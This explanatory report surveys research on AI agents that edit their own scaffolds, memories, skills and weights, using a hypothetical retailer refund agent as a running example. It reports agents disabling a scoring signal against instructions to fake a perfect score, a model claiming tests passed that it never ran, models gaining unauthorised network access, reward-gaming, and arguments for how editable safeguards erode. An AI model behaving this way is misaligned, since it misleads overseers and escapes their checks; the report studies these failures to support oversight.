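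The researchers gave a language model 600 tasks that called for a change to a scaffold. The change worked in 478 cases, but in 197 of those, about 41%, the accompanying undo program failed the test. If an agent had kept every change that improved its performance, it would have accumulated many that it couldn't reliably reverse.

The model then had up to four attempts to repair each undo program, without altering the change itself. The results depended on which operations it could use:

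| Operations available | Feedback on failures | Undo programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | General | 0 of 197 |
| Basic | Exact differences in the state | 38 of 197 |
| Extended | General | 180 of 197 |
| Extended | Exact differences in the state | 167 of 197 |

The basic operations could restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules for choosing a model. The extended operations could also restore files, network connections and the order of steps in the program. With the basic operations, a separate procedure that had full information found a solution for only 48 of the 197 cases, so most of the failures occurred because the model lacked the means to reverse the changes and had little to do with its reasoning. Exact feedback greatly improved success with the basic operations but slightly reduced it with the extended ones. That reduction didn't recur with a second model.

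A simpler method did better still at selective removal. Sah and colleagues made a change, followed it with a second, legitimate one, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring the whole saved state failed in all 300 cases because it also erased the second change. The simpler method, which saves and restores only the parts that the first change touched, worked in all 300 cases when the second change affected something else, while EvoUndo worked in 243. When both changes affected the same part, such as the same list of steps, the simpler method succeeded in 159 cases, including all 131 in which EvoUndo succeeded.

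It may still be useful where nobody can save and restore the old state directly, but the experiments don't show this. For most edits, the retailer would do better to record the old value of everything the edit changes. Two edits to the same part of the scaffold would still need an engineer's attention, since even the better method failed in nearly half of those cases.

Neither method affects anything outside the scaffold, such as other companies' services or the refunds the agent paid while the edited line was in use.

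### Sandboxes, time limits and network limits

Engineers usually test code that agents write for themselves in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can use only the files, computing power and connections it is given. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in sandboxes. An agent could damage its own copy of the code, but it could not change the computer hosting the sandbox or the code that managed the archive and picked parents.

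The sandbox enforced a strict time limit on each run, so nobody had to predict whether a program would ever finish, which is the problem Turing identified. A time limit also caps the resources an agent can use if it gets stuck in a loop, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action that takes only a second.

Network restrictions prevent faulty code from reaching other people's systems or sending out data. The agents' tool for running commands had no internet access, though it could install common software from a local copy. Cutting off all connections is rarely practical, since an agent has to communicate with its model, which often runs on a supplier's computers. Someone must decide which connections to allow and check that the sandbox blocks the rest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which misconfigured test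 environments were connected to the internet and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

A sandbox also has to cover the program that writes the edits. In MOSS, the temporary containers have no access to the user's data or to the live agent's network. But the coding agent that changes the program runs outside them, directly on the host computer, because it needs the tools and connections there. It is therefore less isolated than the untested code it produces.

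Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a version can pass in the containers and still fail with real users and their data. The retailer could make its tests more realistic by using a simulated payment system and copies of old conversations, including complaints about orders of different ages. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends stricter controls for an agent that edits a scaffold than for one that repairs ordinary software, because a scaffold edit affects all the agents' later tasks. It proposes isolated trials, tests for new faults, and human approval for risky changes.

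Once a new version is in use, it needs real access to customers, orders and payments, so the sandbox no longer prevents its mistakes from costing the retailer money. The edit that exempts unhappy customers can get around a thirty-day rule if the rule is in the scaffold, but not if a payment service that the agent can't edit enforces it.

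## When an agent can edit its own checks or improvement procedure

Like the thirty-day limit on refunds, the tests that decide which changes to keep are reliable only where the agent can't edit them. If the retailer's agent can edit the file of test complaints that every new version must handle correctly, passing means little, whether the file holds code, a prompt or a table of cases. Overseers therefore learn less from the type of file edited than from whether the edit can affect the tests, the scores or the procedure that proposes the next edit.

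### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), can rewrite any of its software, including the part that checks rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures expected future success. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

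u(switch now) > u(keep the current software and go on searching)

where u is the utility. Once it finds one, the machine switches. The right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite the search might find later, so the machine won't take a small gain now if waiting for a larger one is worth more. It can even replace its proof searcher, but only after the old searcher has proved that this is worthwhile, taking into account the later rewrites that would follow.

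The guarantee requires consistent axioms and a goal that someone can write down formally. It doesn't ensure that the goal is a good one. If the retailer defined utility as the total of its customers' ratings, the machine might correctly prove that it should refund every customer. There are also a few parts of the design that the machine can't rewrite. It can't change the clock, for example, and in one of Schmidhuber's examples only outside inputs can change the part of memory that records rewards.

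The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, since humans can't do much without a proof either. But engineers routinely accept unproved improvements based on tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the programs can be arbitrary, any fixed proof system misses infinitely many real improvements.

### Accepting a rewrite on its test score

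The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores, which give no such guarantee, and better tests can't fully provide one. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if programs can run for any length of time and their behaviour can depend on the gate.

For any given gate, the proof constructs a program that defeats it. The current agent always gives the wrong answer to some question. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a useless change or rejects a real improvement. Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate, but this proof also shows how a proposer could exploit a gate it can predict.

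The proof no longer works if the gate has a time limit and a finite list of candidates, as real test systems do. The gate can then run every candidate and reliably find one that improves the score within the limit, if there is one. But that score can rise while the agent gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that does this, shown here for four tasks:

| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct if given enough time |
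|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| After one update | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| After two updates | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The original agent solves every task, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each update makes one task fast enough and breaks another. The gate registers only the gain, because the broken task was already over the limit. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss. The retailer has a similar problem because ratings arrive within minutes, while refund costs appear in the accounts weeks later.

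The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person. A person may judge unreliably, but could bring in evidence from outside the automated loop.

### An improvement procedure that can rewrite itself

Research systems differ in how much of the improvement process the agent can edit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a progression from systems that produce better solutions under a fixed procedure, to agents that modify themselves, to systems that also modify the procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine is at the middle stage. Its agents edit themselves, but the program that picks parents and runs tests is fixed, as is the prompt that determines how the system looks for the next improvement.

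In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that last part editable. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It has access to earlier versions, their results and the number of rounds remaining. Testing and the archive work much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

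The change was meant to help outside programming. An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, but one that gets better at reviewing papers may not. Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times on two such jobs. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents had not seen, where higher is better:

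| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, but the first meta agent makes every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but their lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The initial agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly.

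The ability to improve carried over to another job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to improve a task agent that scored zero. They raised its score to 0.620, while the original meta agent typically didn't raise it at all. However, with 200 rounds and no freezing, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 for those with earlier experience. This difference wasn't significant, so the experience may mainly have saved time. The results also don't show improvement that keeps accelerating, since progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

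The meta agents had added tools to track their own progress, including a table of scores and a memory of what had worked. In one entry, a meta agent noted that version 66 was accepting 94% of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version, and planned stricter criteria. Such notes are useful to reviewers, but they also influence what the agent changes next. If the retailer's agent noted that its most generous versions scored best, that note could influence every later version without appearing in any customer conversation.

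The researchers did not let the agents change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. They also hid the final test tasks, limited each program's time and resources, ran everything in sandboxes, and published logs of the edits and results. They acknowledge that hiding the final tests doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the scores used during development, and that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them.

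In a side experiment, the newest agent could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which decides which versions produce descendants. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' rule, but none of the differences was significant. These results give little reason to let agents control the rule, and a bad edit to it could affect the whole search.

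### A perfect score without a solution

A check can also be partly inside the code the agent edits and partly outside it. Zhang and colleagues encountered this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce invented tool calls. In long conversations, the model they used sometimes wrote out a tool request and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. It once reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

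The system scored each new agent on three programming tasks, with a maximum average of 2. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached 2.0 without solving the problem, only two modifications after the original. It disabled a signal that the score relied on, despite an instruction to leave that signal alone.

The scoring functions were outside the agents' code, and the agents couldn't see them in this run. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when the functions were visible, so hiding them reduced the exploitation but didn't prevent it. Moser and colleagues similarly note that a proposer can learn how a hidden gate behaves from what the gate accepts and rejects.

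People found out what had happened because the archive recorded exactly how the agent's code differed from its parent's. The score alone would have made this agent look like the best in the run. This single case doesn't show how often such failures occur or that the model intended to deceive anyone. But it shows that locking the scoring program isn't enough if the agent supplies the evidence being scored. The retailer should count refunds from the payment service's records, not from a log that the agent writes.

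### Why editable safeguards become targets

The security survey by Lin and colleagues contains a general argument that editable safeguards won't last. It has three premises, though Lin and colleagues present the first two as the core of it:

1. The procedure that changes the agent is part of the agent, so it can change too.
2. A safeguard built into the agent is a component like any other, so the same procedure can change it.
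3. The procedure keeps changes that raise a score, and safeguards often lower the score because they take time or block answers that would have done well.

Versions with weaker safeguards will therefore tend to win, even if no model tries to weaken them. Lin and colleagues call this the optimizer-optimizee collapse, because the system doing the optimising is no longer separate from the system being optimised. They express the first premise with a version of the usual update rule, W′ = A(W, φ, r), where the agent's new structure W′ depends on its old structure W, its score φ and the raw feedback r. Unlike in the usual rule, A, the procedure that makes the change, is itself part of W.

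*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second premise with a formal result. In its model of a self-modifying program, some workable series of edits can rewrite any rule in the source code, as well as the code of an evaluator meant to protect that rule. Only something outside the program's write access can protect a rule unconditionally.

The first two premises show only that an agent could remove a safeguard. Whether it tends to do so depends on the third premise, which is about the score. If the retailer's tests heavily penalised every late refund without a staff signature, a version that dropped the signature check would lose to one that kept it. The argument is strongest where the score measures only success at the task, as in most of the experiments so far. Even a Gödel machine might remove a safeguard if its utility function gave the safeguard no value.

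Lin and colleagues accept that the problem is milder when designers control the outer loop, which selects and tests new versions. Yet they put the Darwin Gödel Machine among the systems with the strongest form of collapse. That seems too harsh, because a fixed program selected among its agents. The perfect score in the side experiment shows that this arrangement can also fail, but the system's researchers had an intact archive they could search for the cause.

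### Deciding what belongs in an unmodifiable core

The natural response is to keep the essential checks in a small core that the agent can't change. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the Darwin Gödel Machine an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses a similar division. Its "protected constraints" are the safety rules and an independent evaluator, which the improvement procedure can't read, train on or modify.

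*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a working version for a research agent that edits its own scaffold. The core scores each result in a separate sandbox and never relies on the agent's report of what it ran. It rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. If a change produces a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for review instead of activating it. That last rule would probably help the retailer too, since a sudden jump in ratings could come from better service or from a new tendency to give money away.

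Deciding what the core should contain is much harder. The retailer would certainly include the payment limit, the test complaints and the program that computes scores. But the scores depend on logs, so the core also needs a trustworthy source of records. If a model grades the conversations, its prompt and weights need protection too. The snapshots, the rule for choosing new versions and the program that installs them also need protection. If the core leaves out any of these, the agent may still be able to determine the result of a protected check.

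Putting everything in the core that the agent can't edit also has drawbacks. A large core is harder to verify, and the agent can't repair its faults. In the Infinity Machine, two checking programs written by the operator were exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them. A check that worked for an early version may also need revision. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that a saved verifier in a system called SEAR was wrong about 91% of the later attempts it passed. The same survey recommends that no changeable component both propose a change and judge it. Under that rule, the agent could suggest a better test, but someone else would decide whether to adopt it.

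Somebody must still be able to update the core, for instance when the retailer extends its refund period to sixty days. The protection then partly depends on whoever has that permission, and an agent that drafts the update or summarises the evidence for it can influence their decision without write access. Even if the retailer protects every program that handles ratings, the agent can still influence the customers who give them, for example by issuing a refund to get a five-star rating.

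### When self-modification undermines learning

Even an agent with a sensible goal can change itself so much that its past results no longer predict its future ones. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this using a standard guarantee from learning theory. Given enough examples, a learner will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the cases. The guarantee holds only if the set of available rules isn't too flexible.

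The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, an agent might choose among rules of the form "refund if the order is less than d days old". By choosing d, it can grant or refuse a refund on any one order, but it can't refund the older of two orders and refuse the newer, so the dimension is 1. If the agent could add an exception for every past order, the dimension would be unlimited. It could then fit any history perfectly, so a perfect record would be no evidence about how it will treat the next customer.

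Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(H) ≤ K for every set of rules H the agent can reach

The agent can reach a set of rules through a series of edits if its own acceptance rule allows each one. An agent that values a closer fit to past data, and flexibility even slightly, may keep accepting edits until no limit remains.

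The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single, unchanging source, that the training and validation examples are separate, and that the loss from each error is bounded. It also assumes that the agent changes one aspect of itself at a time, and makes an edit only after proving that it raises utility immediately. The result concerns the number of examples needed, not the computing time.

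To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose two gates. An edit must reduce errors on the validation examples by a set margin, and it must keep flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. They suggest raising the cap in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so doubling it takes four times as much data. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error rate by at least some amount τ, which also limits how many edits the agent can make:

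number of accepted edits ≤ (starting error − lowest achievable error) / τ

If an agent starts with a 30% error rate, can't get below 10%, and must lower the rate by at least 2 percentage points with each edit, it can make at most ten edits. In a numerical experiment, a learner with both gates had a final test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that kept adding flexibility.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can't tamper with the checks. The proof assumes the designers fix the cap and the margin before looking at the validation examples, so it no longer applies if the agent can adjust either one to get an edit accepted.

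It is less clear how much the theorem matters for agents built on language models. Large models often do well on new cases even though they are flexible enough to fit almost anything. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits. This is plausible, but their small experiment is limited evidence for it. The retailer's cases are also not independent draws from an unchanging source, because a reputation for easy refunds will attract more people who want refunds. And the theorem concerns how well an agent learns its task, not whether the task is the right one, so an agent that learned perfectly which refunds earn five stars could pass both gates.

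## Changes that pass from one layer to another

A gate that checks one edit can miss the later changes that edit causes. Tallam describes how an edited self-description can affect what the agent notices, and so what it stores in memory. The stored material may later become training data, and the new weights can then change how the model responds to the original self-description.

### One lesson in five places

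Suppose the retailer's agent adds a line to its self-description about offering refunds early to unhappy customers. Over the next month, it gives more refunds and makes notes about how grateful customers were. It uses these notes to write a refund function and some training material, and a weekly update trains the model on that material. In the graph below, each arrow points from something the agent used to something it produced.

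```text
line in the self-description
  └──> notes about grateful customers
         ├──> refund function
         └──> training material ──> new weights
```

If engineers find the line and restore the old self-description, they remove the line but leave the notes it led to. Nothing in the running agent checks those notes against the line.

| What the engineers restore | Where the lesson survives |
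|---|---|
| The self-description | Notes, function, training material, weights |
| The self-description and the notes | Function, training material, weights |
| All text and code | Weights |
| All text, code and weights | Only outside the agent, in refunds paid and customers' expectations |

The surviving parts can also bring back what the engineers removed. The function keeps issuing refunds, customers keep thanking the agent, and the agent makes new notes. It is therefore safer to switch off every affected part before repairing any of them, as Zhao and colleagues' system does with summaries, skills and small trained components.

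In experiments, derived skills have persisted after their sources were removed. In *SkillJack* (2026), researchers deleted the records from which an agent had derived harmful skills, and the skills still caused violations in 8 of 25 tasks, compared with 10 before the deletion. How long copies last seems to depend on the model. In Chen and colleagues' EVOMAL experiment, agents imitated eight planted skills and saved their own versions. Five rounds after the researchers removed the originals, an agent running on Qwen3 was still storing new copies in 68% of tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal immediately after the removal.

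Some conclusions further down the graph don't need repair. Suppose the agent concluded that it could replace some headphones because they were under warranty and had also been recalled by the manufacturer, either of which was enough. If the warranty date turns out to be wrong, the conclusion still holds because of the recall. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested chains of such conclusions, up to five steps long. A language model recorded only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. Following these records led to about half of everything further down the graph, but to 95–100% of the stored conclusions that had become outdated.

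This works for correcting claims that are true or false, but a habit of generosity is neither, so it is harder to tell which later notes it has made wrong. Deletion also has to cover more memories than correction, because a conclusion that is still true may reveal what a customer wanted erased. Ameur and colleagues' strict rule therefore removes every memory whose writer saw the deleted source, whether or not they used it.

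The retrained model may also respond differently to the restored self-description. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test for agents that keep their files but switch to another model, which the retailer could use after retraining. The retailer would compare three versions: the old model with the files, the new model with the files, and the new model without them. If the new model with the files behaves like the old agent, the files mostly determine the behaviour, but if removing the files changes little, the weights mostly determine it. The retailer would first run the old agent several times to measure how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

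### Restoring an old self-description

Tallam tested the first link in such a chain. The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini to write answers and a larger model, gpt-4.1, to judge them. The original self-description asked for careful, thorough answers that were open about uncertainty. The edited one asked for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. There were four conditions:

- Control: the original self-description and no memories.
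- Edit only: the edited self-description and no memories.
- Edit and memory: the edited self-description and memories of earlier conversations.
- Restored: the original self-description again, with those memories still in place.

Tallam built up the agent's memories by sending it five messages from a user whose team valued speed. In one, the user asked it to remember that momentum mattered more than completeness in a first response, and in another, to start with what to do and compress any uncertainty. The scaffold decided whether to store each exchange.

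The agent then gave advice on five awkward decisions: whether to install a security patch that might break a customer's system, what to do about an odd payment, what to tell a customer about a possible data breach, whether to sign a contract with a vague clause, and whether to release a barely tested software fix. For each answer, the judge saw the task and the current self-description and gave scores from 1 to 7. The score for the edited trait measured how strongly the answer showed the concise, decisive style.

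| Condition | Edited trait | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam divides the change that remained after the restoration by the change before it:

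(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

On this basis, Tallam concludes that about two-thirds of the shift survived. The restored agent also matched its self-description file much less closely than the others did, so anyone who read only that file would have misunderstood how it behaved.

### Whether the edit left anything behind

The control and the restored agent had the same model and self-description, so the memories probably caused the difference between 2.0 and 5.4. This is evidence that stored text can outweigh a self-description, but it doesn't show that the edit had a lasting effect.

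Some of the 3.4 points could reflect good service. The memories came from a user who kept asking for speed, and an agent that gives brief, decisive answers to a team that wants them may be doing its job. But it shouldn't follow such requests completely, because the restored self-description also included an instruction not to leave out important uncertainty for the sake of speed, which matters when customers' data may have leaked.

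The experiment can't show that the edit caused the residue, because it lacked a fifth condition in which the agent received the same five messages under its original self-description. If the agent had also scored 5.4 in that condition, the edit would have had no lasting effect. If it had scored 3.0, then 2.4 of the 3.4 points would have come from the edit's influence on what the agent stored.

The edit alone raised the trait to 7.0, the top of the scale, so the memories couldn't raise it further. The ratio effectively compares the memories' effect under the original self-description (3.4 points) with the edit's effect (5.0 points). These may be two separate effects rather than one that partly faded.

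The sample also has only five tasks, so a one-point change in the score on one task would move the average by 0.2 and the ratio by 0.04. The choice of score matters even more, since the same calculation gives 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for thoroughness. Tallam calls the experiment a narrow proof of concept, and 0.68 shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much survives in other agents.

Tallam ran a second pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three random seeds, which produced 240 answers. The pilot had no judge, and its main measure was how far each answer was in meaning from the control's answer, based on their embeddings. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80.

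These ratios mainly show that adding 50 unrelated texts to the agent's memory changes its answers. The texts were short technical questions and answers written in advance, so the edit had no influence on them, and after the restoration nothing in the agent's context came from the edit. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition but only 575 after the restoration, probably because the model imitated the short stored answers.

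Tallam acknowledges that the pilot doesn't show that lingering memories are the mechanism, and plans a study of 2,700 answers. It adds a condition with the memory cleared and one with neutral filler text of the same length. The filler should help separate the effect of the memories' content from that of a longer context. But the planned conditions still don't include an agent that writes its own memories under the original self-description.

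The retailer could run the missing comparison itself. It would give two copies of its agent the same customer messages, include the refund line in only one copy's self-description, and let both copies make notes. It would then remove the line and compare how many refunds each copy then offered.

### Tracking a lesson through its changes of role

To find every part of the graph, engineers need to know how each part came about. Chen and colleagues propose keeping a record whenever stored information changes its place, form or permissions. They write each step as

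(s, ℓ, σ) → (s′, ℓ′, σ′)

Here s is what holds the information, such as a memory entry or a skill. Its safety attributes, ℓ, include where it came from, what the agent may use it for and who may see it. The setting, σ, is the session or system in which the agent uses it. Each step also has an operation (add, abstract, activate, modify, forget, propagate or migrate) and a condition that authorised it. If something goes wrong, the record should also show which safety attribute was lost, where the failure became visible and what could repair it.

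Chen and colleagues rank the roles that information can have, from observation through evidence, task context and procedure to action. The refund lesson could go through all five:

| What happens | Operation | New role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves one five-star conversation about a refund | Add | Observation |
| It summarises several conversations as "customers appreciate quick refunds" | Abstract | Evidence |
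| The scaffold puts the summary into the context for a new complaint | Activate | Task context |
| The agent writes a function that refunds unhappy customers | Migrate | Procedure |
| The function pays a customer | Activate | Action |

The summary is worded the same in memory as in the context, so an auditor who compared only the text would not notice that it had begun to influence a decision. Chen and colleagues would allow information to take on a more lasting, general or powerful role only if someone has authorised the new role, the safety attributes still hold in the new setting, the agent has not discarded evidence against the lesson, and the link to the source remains. The refund lesson would probably fail the third condition, because the agent saves its five-star refunds and has no reason to save the cases where it was right to refuse.

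Some evidence suggests that keeping track of authority helps. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, pairs histories that contain the same claim but authorises the agent to act on it in only one of them. When the system stored an authority label with each memory, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0% across 350 pairs, while success on authorised tasks barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. However, labels can't restore memories that the agent never stored. The test also ended with the agent's action, so it didn't cover repair.

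Following each step also reveals problems that a final test can miss. In SkillMisevo-Bench, another benchmark they describe, agents learned from a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. The other six still had unsafe skills in their libraries that another task might have triggered.

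### What is missing on repair

Chen and colleagues find that research has concentrated on admitting, retrieving and blocking stored information, and that there is little evidence on repairing what agents derive from it. They compare twelve groups of evaluations, some of which contain several studies. Only three groups test rollback or verification of deletion, and they do so only partly. None tests whether a user can challenge what an agent has stored.

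One harmful refund proves that a lesson got through, but it is harder to prove that a repair worked, because the repair has to cover every place from which the lesson could return. Engineers can check only the derived content they know about, and summaries often don't show where their content came from. Ding and colleagues point out that once a summary loses its sources, no one can trace the connection when something later has to be deleted. The retailer therefore has to record the sources when the agent writes the summary, since it may be impossible to reconstruct them once someone complains.

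Chen and colleagues recommend that, after a repair, the agent resume learning for a set number of updates and then repeat the same test cases. If needless refunds return, engineers may be able to tell from the records whether an overlooked copy caused them or the agent learned the lesson again from new ratings. A repair report should also list anything the engineers couldn't reach, such as another agent's memory.

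Repair can also reduce useful behaviour. The SafeEvolve system repairs unsafe skills and retires those that remain risky. On SkillMisevo-Bench, it reduced harm in new sessions from 21.33% to 4.00% of cases, but success on useful tasks in those sessions fell from 53.33% to 40.67%. Chen and colleagues note that some descendants need only a correction or a narrower scope. For example, the retailer's note about faulty headphones could stay even if it came from a conversation that ended in a needless refund.

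### Whether close review moves changes elsewhere

Reviewers look most closely at the layers they can read. Tallam argues that this can push changes into other layers. Suppose the retailer's reviewers reject every line about generous refunds in the self-description, but the agent still gets higher ratings when it gives refunds. Any process that keeps whatever raises the ratings will then favour a memory, skill or training update that gets past the reviewers and makes the agent more generous with refunds, without changing the self-description.

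Selection by ratings is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend it. Tallam compares it to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If the retailer treats a stable self-description as proof that the agent is stable, changes elsewhere can make that proof worthless.

The argument is plausible, but Tallam doesn't test it, and the evidence from other work is indirect. Cursor's coding model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool requests and, after engineers fixed that, by asking unnecessary questions. This shows that training can produce a second workaround after engineers block the first, but both changes were in the weights. *SkillJack* shows that harmful content can be harder to detect once an agent has turned its records into skills. But the researchers had planted that content, so the result doesn't show that ordinary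 learning would move a lesson to a less visible layer.

A direct test would compare two copies of an agent with the same tasks and ratings. Reviewers would block lines about refunds in one copy's self-description and leave the other copy alone. If the argument is right, the first copy should develop more lessons about refunds in its memory, skills or weights than the second. Checking only the first copy would prove little, because the lessons might have appeared without any review.

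The effect also depends on what the agent can change. Many agents can easily switch from editing a self-description to editing a memory, but most don't control the training process needed to change their weights. Closer review might also simply reduce the number of bad lessons.

### Three routes to changed goals

A lesson about refunds could remain a narrow habit, or it could become part of a broader change in the agent's goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post in a forum series, describes three ways that agents that keep learning after release might acquire new goals.

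The first is training on the job. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks that support the behaviour it wants and remove those that don't. After release, the agent learns from whatever work it is given, and mostly learns to do well at it. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. The retailer's agent could learn to seek high ratings in general, and then flatter customers as well as refund them.

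However, not every job rewards bad behaviour, and the post expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make an assistant's values harder to override. It suggests that developers could repeat some of this training every day. Limiting how far an agent can drift from the version its developer tested would also help.

The second route is value systematisation, a term the post takes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as some people move from everyday moral rules to the view that only total welfare matters. Conflicts between goals could trigger this. For example, if policy and customer satisfaction keep conflicting, the retailer's agent might conclude that the policy was only ever a means of satisfying customers. Persistent memory could carry that conclusion into later conversations.

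Several researchers dispute that reflection on goals would have this effect. They argue that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers might train it not to question its instructions. The paper replies that planning often involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so the agent would be in the habit of questioning goals anyway. It acknowledges that it is less obvious that the agent would also question its highest-level goals. Not every such change would be bad, since reflection can also resolve real conflicts between values.

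The third route is the spread of values between agents through shared memories or weight updates. The post draws on Alex Mallen's argument that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. Documented cases so far have mostly depended on people, such as users who share prompts that bring out a particular persona. The argument is also a better explanation of how such values might spread than of how an agent would first acquire them. Giving each agent its own memory store would block the most direct path, though agents could still learn from one another's output.

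The routes could combine. An agent might pick up a bad tendency at work, turn it into a general goal through reflection and pass it on, though this sequence is still speculative. The paper describes all the risks as much more serious if updates are unreadable and have no limit, and considers companies somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public. But it warns that competition could change this, especially if agents without limits turn out to be much more capable. Readable memories, however, could make changes in goals easier to notice.

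The retailer would find it hard to tell a new goal from a new habit. It could block refunds in a test and see what the agent does for unhappy customers. An agent with only a refund habit might go back to the policy, while one that had come to value ratings above everything might offer vouchers, promise exceptions or ask for a good review. But an agent that did those things might just have learned several habits, so the test would need situations unlike any in its past work.

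A commenter objected that the post left out wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work the signal is meant to measure. One of the authors agreed that it deserved a mention but considered it less central, because a model could also interfere with its reward during ordinary training, and an agent that learns on the job doesn't necessarily have access to its reward. The author conceded that continual learning still makes wireheading more likely, because the agent may gain direct control of the reward or learn enough about how it works to take control.

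## Which layers are hardest to oversee

No layer of an agent is the hardest to oversee on every test. The table below splits each of the three tests in two and gives a short judgement for each layer. The judgements assume that engineers have kept the old versions, which they often haven't.

| Layer | Seeing the change | Predicting its effect | Full rollback | Selective removal | Limiting its reach | Keeping it away from the checks |
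|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Easy | Hard without rerunning the agent | Easy | Easy for separate entries, hard after a full rewrite | Easy for one task, harder for a standing prompt | Easy, unless a check is a prompt the agent can edit |
| Memory | Easy for one entry, hard for a large store | Hard, because it depends on retrieval | Easy | Hard once other entries derive from it | Fairly easy with separate stores | Fairly easy, unless a check relies on the agent's own records |
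| Skill library | Easy | Moderate, since engineers can test code | Easy | Moderate, with a list of dependent skills | Fairly easy with permissions for each skill | Fairly easy with the same permissions |
| Weights | Very hard to interpret | Very hard | Easy and exact | Very hard without special records | Easy to lock, hard to confine once changed | Easy, unless the same model does the grading |
| Scaffold code | Easy | Moderate to hard, because it depends on the model | Easy, but the agent's data stays as it is | Usually easy, unless later edits overlap | Easy in a sandbox, hard in live use | Hard if the checks are in the same program |

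Changes to the weights are the hardest to understand and to remove selectively, and their effects are the hardest to predict. But restoring a checkpoint undoes them exactly, and a company can easily stop an agent from retraining its model at all. Scaffold code is almost the opposite, because any programmer can read an edit to it, but the edit may disable the tests meant to catch it. Any ranking of the layers depends on how much importance each column is given, and two published rankings differ widely on this.

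### A score for each layer

Tallam scores each layer by how hard it is to govern:

g = (rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility)) / (observability + 0.05)

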